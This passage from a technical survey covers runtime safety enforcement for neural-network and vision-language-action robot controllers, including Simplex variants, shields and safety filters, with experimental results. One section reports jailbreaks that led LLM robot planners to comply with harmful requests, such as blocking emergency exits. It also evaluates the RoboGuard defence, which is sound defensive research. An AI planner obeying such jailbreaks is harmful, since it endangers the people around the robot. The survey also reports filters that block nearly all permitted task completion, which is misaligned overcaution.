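SOTER, like the original Simplex, needs a fallback controller that is proven safe. This requirement became a problem when the advanced controller was a neural network and the plant was complicated. Standard methods can produce a proven safe controller and its recoverable set for a linear plant, but there is no equally direct method for nonlinear plants. Switching to the fallback also doesn't correct a network that keeps making the same mistake.

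### Retraining the network after a switch

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) kept the provably safe controller and the usual one-step switching test, and added retraining to reduce the neural network's repeated mistakes. The plant never carries out a command that would take it out of the recoverable set, but a retraining module records the command with a large penalty. While the safe controller is in charge, the network keeps computing commands that do not reach the plant. The module simulates where each command would have led, calculates the reward and updates the network.

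The penalty was essential. In a test on an inverted pendulum, the researchers trained some networks only on safe commands, replacing every unsafe command in the training data with a safe one. They trained others on the unsafe commands, with penalties. They then ran each network from 1,000 starting states. The networks trained only on safe commands issued an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never issued one.

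The main test used a simulated rover that had to stay at least 20 cm from obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed 20 cm to stop from top speed. The researchers added 1 cm for the blind spots between its sensors. When the rover is at top speed, the safe controller therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 41 cm of an obstacle. It brakes, turns the rover to a clear heading and drives on until every obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The extra 40 cm, which the rover covers in five steps at top speed, prevents rapid switching between controllers.

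The safe controller took over in 456 of 10,000 trips, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network without the safe controller, from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Result | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
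| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. But the obstacles never moved, so the table mostly shows that the network learned this particular course. The rover also still needs the switch, because there were eight unrecoverable commands in 1,000 trips.

A second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The system cannot reverse an overdose, so the fallback just turns off the pump. With a deliberately undertrained network, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

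### A switching rule from a barrier certificate

Engineers still had to work out when to switch. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derived the switching rule automatically from the proof that the fallback is safe. This proof is a function h, called a barrier certificate, that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the safe controller, h can never fall from a positive value to a negative one, so any state where h is positive is recoverable.

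Yang and colleagues had used barrier certificates for switching, but their decision module had to compute a reachable set at every check. Damare and colleagues instead use a Taylor expansion to predict the barrier certificate's value, h, one period ahead from its present value and rates of change. They then subtract the largest error the prediction could contain. The safe controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the plant might leave the range of states for which they calculated that error.

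In the braking example, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 3.6 m and 5 m/s, h is 1.1 m. Under full acceleration it falls at 10 m/s, half because the drone is approaching the wall and half because its braking distance is growing, so the predicted value 0.1 s later is 0.1 m. Subtracting the maximum error of 0.05 m leaves 0.05 m, so the advanced controller stays in control. At 3.55 m the result is zero and the safe controller takes over, at the same distance as in the earlier calculation.

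Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where a neural network had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target. To measure how cautious the rule was, they used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the rule triggered the switch about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

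They also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's input that would make it issue an unrecoverable command, and found 5 to 8 in each of three versions of the microgrid. All of these changes led to violations when the network ran alone, but the switch prevented them all. The network was worth using because it settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds in the simplest version, compared with 102.3 for the safe controller.

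The rule takes little computation to evaluate, but someone has to find the certificate first. The certificates for the microgrid were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms.

### Simulating the fallback at every step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) reduced what engineers have to prove by splitting the fallback in two. A recovery policy, which can be another unverified neural network, brings the robot to rest, for example by slowing a running robot until it stands still. An equilibrium policy then keeps the robot at rest, and needs a proof only for a small region around each resting state.

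At each step, a program simulates the learned controller's next command followed by up to N steps of the recovery policy. It passes the command only if the simulated robot reaches one of the proved regions without breaking the safety rule. Otherwise the fallback acts, which is safe by the same induction as in earlier switching designs. A poor recovery policy fails more simulations, so it reduces performance but not safety.

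Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within about 9° of vertical. The network did this on its own in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but in runs of 1,000 steps almost none of the states it passed through were safe. With the shield, the pole stayed within its limit at both lengths. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart barely moved, because it could never leave the small region proved safe.

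The proof assumes that the simulation predicts the robot's motion exactly. The guarantee was not strict even in this test, because Bastani computed the proved region from a polynomial approximation of the pole's motion. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), Li and Bastani allowed for random disturbances with a known distribution. They estimated from sampled runs how far the robot might stray, so their guarantee holds only with high probability.

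A fallback designed only for safety can also undo progress on the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani, 2024) uses a planner to search for recovery actions that are safe and also advance the task. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several fallbacks in parallel. If a simulation ends before the robot reaches a state where it can safely remain, it shows only that the robot is safe for the simulated period, and the filter may later have no safe command available.

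### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, went further and allowed the whole fallback to be wrong. Their fallback is a planner that produces a list of future commands, and the decision module trusts only lists that it has checked. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
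2. The planner adds further commands to make a complete backup plan that begins with it.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plant stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, this plan replaces the stored one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

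If the new plan fails the check or arrives too late, the module keeps following the old one. It tries again at the next step, and the advanced controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

Suppose the drone in the braking example is flying at 5 m/s, 3.2 m from the wall, and its advanced controller commands it to hold that speed. The planner produces a plan to hold speed for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop and hover. This plan needs 3.0 m, so the module stores it and sends its first command. At 2.7 m, the advanced controller again commands the drone to hold its speed, but the new plan would also need 3.0 m. The module rejects it and sends the next stored command, which is to brake. If the drone kept following the stored plan, it would stop 20 cm from the wall. Once it slows below 2 m/s, however, a plan that begins by holding its current speed passes the check again.

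The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a plan that is safe forever. After each command, the rest of that plan is still safe from the state the plant has reached, and the module replaces it only with another plan that is safe forever. The system therefore stays safe whatever commands the two controllers issue, provided the module's check is correct. Storing the plan matters because a planner that found a safe plan at one step may fail to find it again at the next.

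The first test simulated robots crossing a circle to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The planner was an optimisation program, and the researchers cut its computation short to provoke mistakes. With seven robots, the planner eventually produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected this plan and used the stored one, which kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the module fell back on stored commands ten times. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

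The check in this test treats a plan as safe forever if the robots end up moving in straight lines that do not cross. However, a fast robot could still break the distance rule by overtaking a slow one on a parallel line half a unit away. The planner makes this less likely by sending the robots outwards from the centre, but the check as described does not rule it out.

The second test simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. Flying within 500 feet of another aircraft counts as a near collision, and the researchers set the decision module's limit at 1,500 feet.

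| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | no collision, distance not given |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended routes. The final check is also sounder here, because two aircraft flying straight at constant speed never approach each other again once they start moving apart.

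### Less to prove, more to compute

These designs replace proofs with computation on board:

| Design | What engineers prove in advance | What the computer does at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | the fallback is safe throughout its recoverable set | predicts one step |
| Barrier-based Simplex | the same, by finding a barrier certificate | evaluates a polynomial |
| Model predictive shielding | the fallback can hold the robot near rest | simulates a whole recovery |
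| Black-Box Simplex | the check on plans is correct | makes and simulates a whole plan |

The F-16 test shows how much computation the simulations can require. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. The 15 aircraft started almost a minute's flight from the centre, and simulating a one-minute plan for each in turn would take about 16 seconds, but the advanced controller issues a new command every two seconds. More processors would help, and a late answer is not dangerous because the aircraft continue with their stored plan. But that plan initially has them flying in circles, so if the computer were always late, they would stay safe but never get across.

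The check is also only as accurate as the model it uses. Mehmood and colleagues can allow for uncertainty by computing reachable sets, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics. They consider this intractable at present for large nonlinear systems, so the F-16 results rely on plain simulation. A stored list of commands cannot correct for a gust of wind, so the plant's possible positions spread out as the plan gets longer.

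*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* moves most of the computation back to the design stage. Its method calculates in advance where each of several fallback controllers can recover a wheeled robot on paths of different curvature. On board, the decision module combines only the results that apply to the path ahead. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst on a real robot with a neural network trained by imitation. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but the researchers needed more realistic simulations to find how far ahead to predict for a real robot.

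Researchers do not yet agree that the fallback controller can go unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because realistic learning-based systems still cannot be completely verified, but its version includes a verified safe controller.

### Keeping the network's software away from the motors

Neural networks usually run on Linux with large third-party libraries, which makes their timing unpredictable and gives attackers many ways in. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a hypervisor to isolate the network from the safe controller and the monitor on the same computer. Only the part with the safe controller and the monitor can command the motors. This gives much of the protection of Bak and colleagues' separate chip without the extra hardware.

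They first balanced a real pendulum on a rotating arm, using an ellipsoid as the recoverable set. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied it and then returned control to the network. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network's output is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds available.

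To save time, the monitor checked the present state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set and their experiments never produced a failure. That is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but omitting the prediction removes the central step of the Simplex proof.

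Their second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between laser scans. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor still limited the rover's speed, and the rover finished the course. The researchers set the limits by experiment and kept the side distances small, because larger ones would have repeatedly stopped the rover in a corridor two metres wide.

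### Learning in a forest

In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) had a four-legged robot learn while walking through a real forest, with all computing on board. The robot's neural network issues commands 20 times a second. A fallback that does not learn runs 200 times a second and takes over if the robot comes within 1.2 m of an obstacle or its body is more than 15 cm above or below its normal height.

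The network also learns from the fallback's commands. Phan and colleagues had avoided this, because a network that imitates a cautious controller may become cautious too. Cai and colleagues go further and mix the network's command with commands the fallback used in similar situations, giving these more weight as the robot nears the edge of its safe set. They compared their method, CogRun, with model predictive shielding and two of their group's earlier methods, over 20 learning trips each:

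| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered impassable ground | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The published total for the Runtime Learning Machine contains a misprint, and the 11 here follows from its nine failures.

Model predictive shielding failed on half its trips despite its safety proof. The proof requires an exact model of the robot's motion, which is hard to supply for loose stones and packed dirt. Cai and colleagues do not describe how they set up the competing methods, so the setup could explain some of the gap. Also, with only 20 trips, a record of no falls would still be compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 14%, if the trips were independent.

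CogRun's switch has no look-ahead, so the fallback takes over only after the robot has left the safe set, as in Sha and colleagues' 1995 design. Safety therefore depends on the margin between the edge of that set and an actual failure. A clearance of 1.2 m gives a walking robot room to stop, but a robot that is already toppling may be unable to recover by the time its height triggers the switch.

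Some movements have no safe stopping point. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a humanoid that performs acrobatics and has two learned fallbacks. One tries to return the robot to standing, and the other makes it fall in a way that protects its head and hands. Learned predictors choose between them. When the researchers triggered each fallback by hand on the real robot, the first succeeded in 17 of 19 trials and the second in 12 of 16. The complete system, set to intervene more readily than usual, succeeded in 15 of 18.

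## Robots driven by vision-language-action models (2024 to 2026)

Most enforcers guard a controller built for one machine, and their rules use quantities the machine can measure, such as the distance to a wall. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion, so the same controller can clear a table or sort parts.

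Enforcement is harder for these robots because nobody has listed the hazards in advance. The instruction "put the sugar cube in the cup" does not mention the bottle next to the cup, and no verified map contains it. Software has to determine from a camera image that there is a bottle, where it is, and that the arm should not touch it. The safety rule may also be only a sentence, such as "do not harm anyone", which a program cannot check until it is translated into conditions for a particular room.

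Some robots use a large language model to write a plan, such as "go to the kitchen, then inspect the sink", which ordinary software carries out. An enforcer can check that plan before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model usually outputs motion directly, so the enforcer has to correct the motion. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design that works at both levels. A slow loop translates instructions into formal logic about once a second, while a fast geometric filter corrects individual movements.

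### Checking plans

Carefully worded prompts, called jailbreaks, can make a language model disregard its safety training. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presented RoboGuard, which is designed to keep a robot safe even when its planner has been jailbroken.

The designer first writes a few rules in plain English. The team used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot explores, it maps regions, the objects in them and the routes between them. A second language model reads the rules and the map and writes temporal-logic rules for that place. For example, if the map shows a person in region 3, the model might write "never go to region 3". This model never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly.

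An ordinary program turns the temporal-logic rules into an automaton and checks the proposed plan against it. If the plan breaks the rules, the program replaces it with one that obeys them. Otherwise, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the rules, whatever the planner proposed, but their proof does not cover whether the second model wrote the right rules.

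The RoboGuard evaluation covered seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings. Under the strongest jailbreak prepared in advance, the unguarded planner complied with 92.3% of harmful requests. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3% and let every harmless task through. Attackers who could also read the map and the generated rules succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbroken requests, though a sample this small is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

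The remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules, for instance in tests that depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the second model wrote its rules without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it cannot write a rule about a person the robot has not detected.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for robots doing household tasks, where the danger of an action often depends on circumstances. Turning on a microwave is harmless if it contains food but not if it contains a metal fork. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the objects in view and retrieves similar cases from a memory. It then writes a short test in Python, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. A Python interpreter runs the test, and the guard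 blocks the action if the test finds a danger.

RoboSafe also derives ordering rules from the instruction. These can require one action to come before another, follow it immediately, or follow it within a set number of steps. If the robot turns on a stove and does not turn it off in time, the guard inserts the missing action and then resumes the original plan, much as an edit automaton inserts actions into a program's output.

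The table gives averages over three planning programs in simulated homes. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge how dangerous each action is, and AgentSpec uses rules written by people.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe prevented most of the dangerous tasks but also most of the harmless ones. RoboSafe did well on both kinds of task, but it was much weaker on long tasks with rules about the order of actions, where it raised the share of safe plans only from 10% to 37%. RoboSafe has no safety proof. Its interpreter runs each test exactly as written, but a neural network writes the test and supplies the facts it uses.

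### Filtering the motion of the whole arm

Checking a plan does not prevent a robot's forearm from knocking over a glass while its hand reaches for a plate. *VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a filter that sits behind a vision-language-action model and uses a control barrier function to correct commands that would bring the gripper too close to an obstacle. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to more of the arm and to hazards that move. The filter works as follows:

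1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and names the object that the robot should leave alone.
2. A detector that accepts any phrase finds this object in each camera view and draws a box round it.
3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the boxes into points in space. A program discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest.
4. Five more ellipsoids represent the gripper, wrist and forearm. Twenty times a second, the filter looks for the command closest to the model's own that satisfies five barrier conditions, one for each ellipsoid on the arm.
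5. If the hazard moves, a tracker follows points on it from image to image and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid every quarter of a second.

Each barrier function measures the gap between one part of the arm and the hazard. The filter uses α = 10 per second, so a part 5 cm away may approach a stationary hazard at up to 0.5 m/s, and a part 1 cm away at up to 0.1 m/s. The filter does not protect the elbow and upper arm because they have no ellipsoids.

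Agarwal tested the filter on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The results below are averages over six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard. An episode counts as a collision if the hazard shifts by more than about a millimetre from where it should be.

| Filter | Collisions | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
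|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The small drop in task completion was not statistically significant. If only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts as a collision, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a real tabletop arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

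The filter adds little delay. In 99% of steps, the barrier calculation took no more than 2.2 milliseconds of the 50 available. The model took about 177 milliseconds to produce each batch of ten commands. Naming and finding the hazard took about 1.6 seconds, but this happened only once per episode.

The underlying proof requires a stationary hazard, exact shapes and positions, continuous control and an arm that starts clear of the hazard. It also requires that some command always satisfies all five conditions. The working filter does not meet these requirements. Its conditions ignore the hazard's speed, and a hazard moving at 50 mm/s, as in the tests, travels 12.5 mm between updates. If no command satisfies all five conditions, the filter sends the model's original command, whereas Simplex would switch to a safe controller. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as a test result,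 not a guarantee.

### The camera as the weak link

Even a correct barrier calculation can fail to prevent a collision if the ellipsoid is in the wrong place. With stationary hazards, the multi-link filter had collisions in 25.2% of episodes when it located the hazard by camera, and in 14.4% when the simulator supplied the exact position and shape. Camera errors therefore explain much, but not all, of the remaining risk.

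In 6 of 624 episodes with a moving hazard, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. These errors could not be seen in the overall collision rate, which was the same as with correct names. For a robot working near a person, such a mistake could matter far more than a small error in distance.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that predicts the results of actions with an exact simulator. The filter raised safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but a real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead identifies the hazard from the vision-language-action model's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects its output. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent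 Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a constraint stated in a sentence. A learned critic estimates whether the next action would break the constraint, and if so, the filter switches to a learned safe policy. The barrier proof does not apply to this filter because the critic and the safe policy are both neural networks.

Camera images can also be out of date. Many vision-language-action models produce a batch of commands from one image, and the robot carries out several of them before the model receives another. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's joint readings and recent commands to predict the gripper's position and motion in the image. If the joints have moved but the image has not changed, the image is probably stale.

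Depending on the fault, ActFovea can repair part of an image, compensate for a short delay, or have the robot execute fewer commands before its next observation. The tests used the model π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each entry in the table.

| Fault | Success without the fault | Success with the fault | With the fault and ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern laid over part of the image | 93.0% | 49.3% | 90.3% |
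| Images three frames late | 92.6% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Gradual drift in the commands | 92.7% | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the image froze permanently, ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more small movements. Without the stopping mechanism, the robot carried out about 259 more actions. A simpler rule that paused the robot whenever an image looked old never let it finish a task under a constant delay.

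Yu and colleagues call this stop a safe failure but give no formal guarantee against collisions. Their detector combines fixed rules and weights chosen by the designers, and nobody has proved that it will recognise every fault. Stopping is safe only if the arm is in a harmless position and nothing moves into it.

Research has focused more on correcting the robot's actions than on verifying the information those actions are based on. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 61 defences published up to August 2026 and found that most of the attention had gone to actions and run-time protection. They list the integrity of the robot's record of its surroundings among the less explored problems.

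### When corrections stop the task

Repeated corrections can prevent a robot from doing its job. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme case shield collapse. In one simulated task, an arm has to put an onion in a bowl without disturbing nearby bottles. The model succeeded 81.3% of the time on its own and 1.3% of the time with AEGIS in place.

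In the run shown, the model kept moving the gripper towards the onion, and the filter kept pushing it away from the bottles. The filter corrected every command from step 40 to step 88, and the episode ran out of time at step 309. The onion was so close to the bottles that avoiding them also meant avoiding the onion. The filter prevented very little harm, because the model's average score for unwanted contact on this task was already only 0.07, compared with 53 on a similar task with a tomato.

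As with the robot stuck in front of a pillar, the controller keeps issuing a command that the filter blocks. A vision-language-action model has an additional weakness because it learned from demonstrations in which nobody corrected the arm. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can push the robot into situations those demonstrations did not cover, and its remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations before training.

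Cui and colleagues instead retrain the model on the corrections. Their method, FailBank, runs the model without interference while a filter records the corrections it would have made. A program keeps those that look useful given what happened next, along with uncorrected actions from successful runs. FailBank then trains a small add-on to the model on these records and accepts the result only if the model's behaviour on separate data has not changed too much.

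The filter must not intervene while training data are collected. In 46 paired episodes, an active filter prevented five failures and caused eight. Those eight made up 89% of the failures recorded with the filter on, so a model trained on the recorded failures would mostly have learned about problems the filter had caused.

The table gives success rates on the five harder tasks, followed by the average over these and five easier ones. FailBank's data came from only one task, the easier version of the mango task.

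| Task | Model alone | With AEGIS | After FailBank, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | 81.3% | 1.3% | 82.7% |
| Tomato | 74.0% | 28.7% | 84.9% |
| Mango | 89.3% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Apple | 8.0% | 7.3% | 34.2% |
| Lemon | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 66.0% | 49.1% | 74.5% |

Retraining reduced average unwanted contact from 47.8 to 30.8, close to the 29.0 reached with AEGIS. The recording filter received exact positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to use camera images, so FailBank learned from better information. The retrained model also runs without a filter, so nothing overrides it when it makes a mistake. A barrier calculation produced some of its training data, but no proof covers the model's learned behavior.

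### Checking that a safe future remains

The arm beside the bottles was in no immediate danger and could have hovered there safely forever. Keeping a system within its recoverable set does not prevent this, because the robot may be unable to finish its task from a recoverable state. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a safe dead end if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the model with no chance of completing the task safely, though another controller might still succeed from the same position.

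They derive an ideal score for each possible action a:

score(a) = π(a) × e^(βR(a) − λC(a)) × Z(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the model would choose action a, R(a) and C(a) are the action's immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ set their weights. Z(a) measures the safe, successful futures that would remain after the action, again weighted by reward and cost. If β and λ are both zero, Z(a) is the probability that the robot will finish the task safely after taking the action.

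Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to reaching straight for the onion and 30% to going round the bottles. If reaching straight leads to safe completion 10% of the time and going round does so 60% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.07 and 0.18, so the robot should go round. A check of only the next movement might pass both actions, and the robot would then reach straight for the onion.

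The formula is exact, but a robot cannot calculate Z(a) while it is moving. The practical method, VICS-G, ranks a few candidate actions after an alarm, using estimates from the current image and recent history. A second theorem limits how much worse its choice can be than the ideal one if the estimates are close enough and at least one workable action ranks above every dead end. The robot cannot confirm these conditions as it runs. If the alarm fails to go off, VICS-G does not evaluate any alternatives.

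In six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of those of the model alone. In one selected episode, in which a robot had to find an apple, the model alone failed with a safety cost of 23. A method that considered only immediate safety ended the episode early with a safety cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Finishing the task at a higher safety cost might be better than stopping early if the robot is brushing against furniture, but not if it is carrying a knife near a child.

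*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to judge each batch of five actions before the robot carries it out. The training labels came from another network's estimates of future reward, with an extra penalty for actions shortly before a failure. If a batch scores too low, the vision-language-action model generates another, up to five attempts.

On test data, Pre-VLA passed 2.0% of the bad batches and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. Average task success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several batches brought no consistent improvement. Each check took about 184 milliseconds, and the checks and extra attempts together raised the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. A delay that long may be acceptable for an arm moving objects on a table, but not for one working around moving people.

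If all five batches fail Pre-VLA's check, the robot still carries out the one with the highest predicted score, so Pre-VLA is not a strict enforcer. The 2.0% figure measures agreement with labels that a network helped to produce, so it is not an accident rate. No part of the check has a safety proof.

### Training safety into the model

*ShieldVLA* by Tayal and Nambi (2026) addresses safety during training and runs no shield when the robot is working. During training, a vision-language model scores each camera image on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the robot's room to manoeuvre. A second network learns from these scores to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value, which indicates whether the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards only progress on the task where that value is comfortably positive, and only a return to safety elsewhere.

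Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, which penalises unsafe behaviour throughout training, in five simulated environments. On average, ShieldVLA reduced the safety cost by 57% and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. An episode counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation, and ShieldVLA succeeded in 32% to 68% of episodes, depending on the environment.

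The robot needs no hazard detector at run time, and no filter delays its commands or blocks its path. But ShieldVLA learns the Hamilton-Jacobi value from finite data and a vision-language model's scores, so the evidence for its safety is entirely experimental, as it is for learned filters. Agarwal regards training and filtering as complementary, because training for safety adds no delay at run time and a filter can protect a newly named object without retraining the model.
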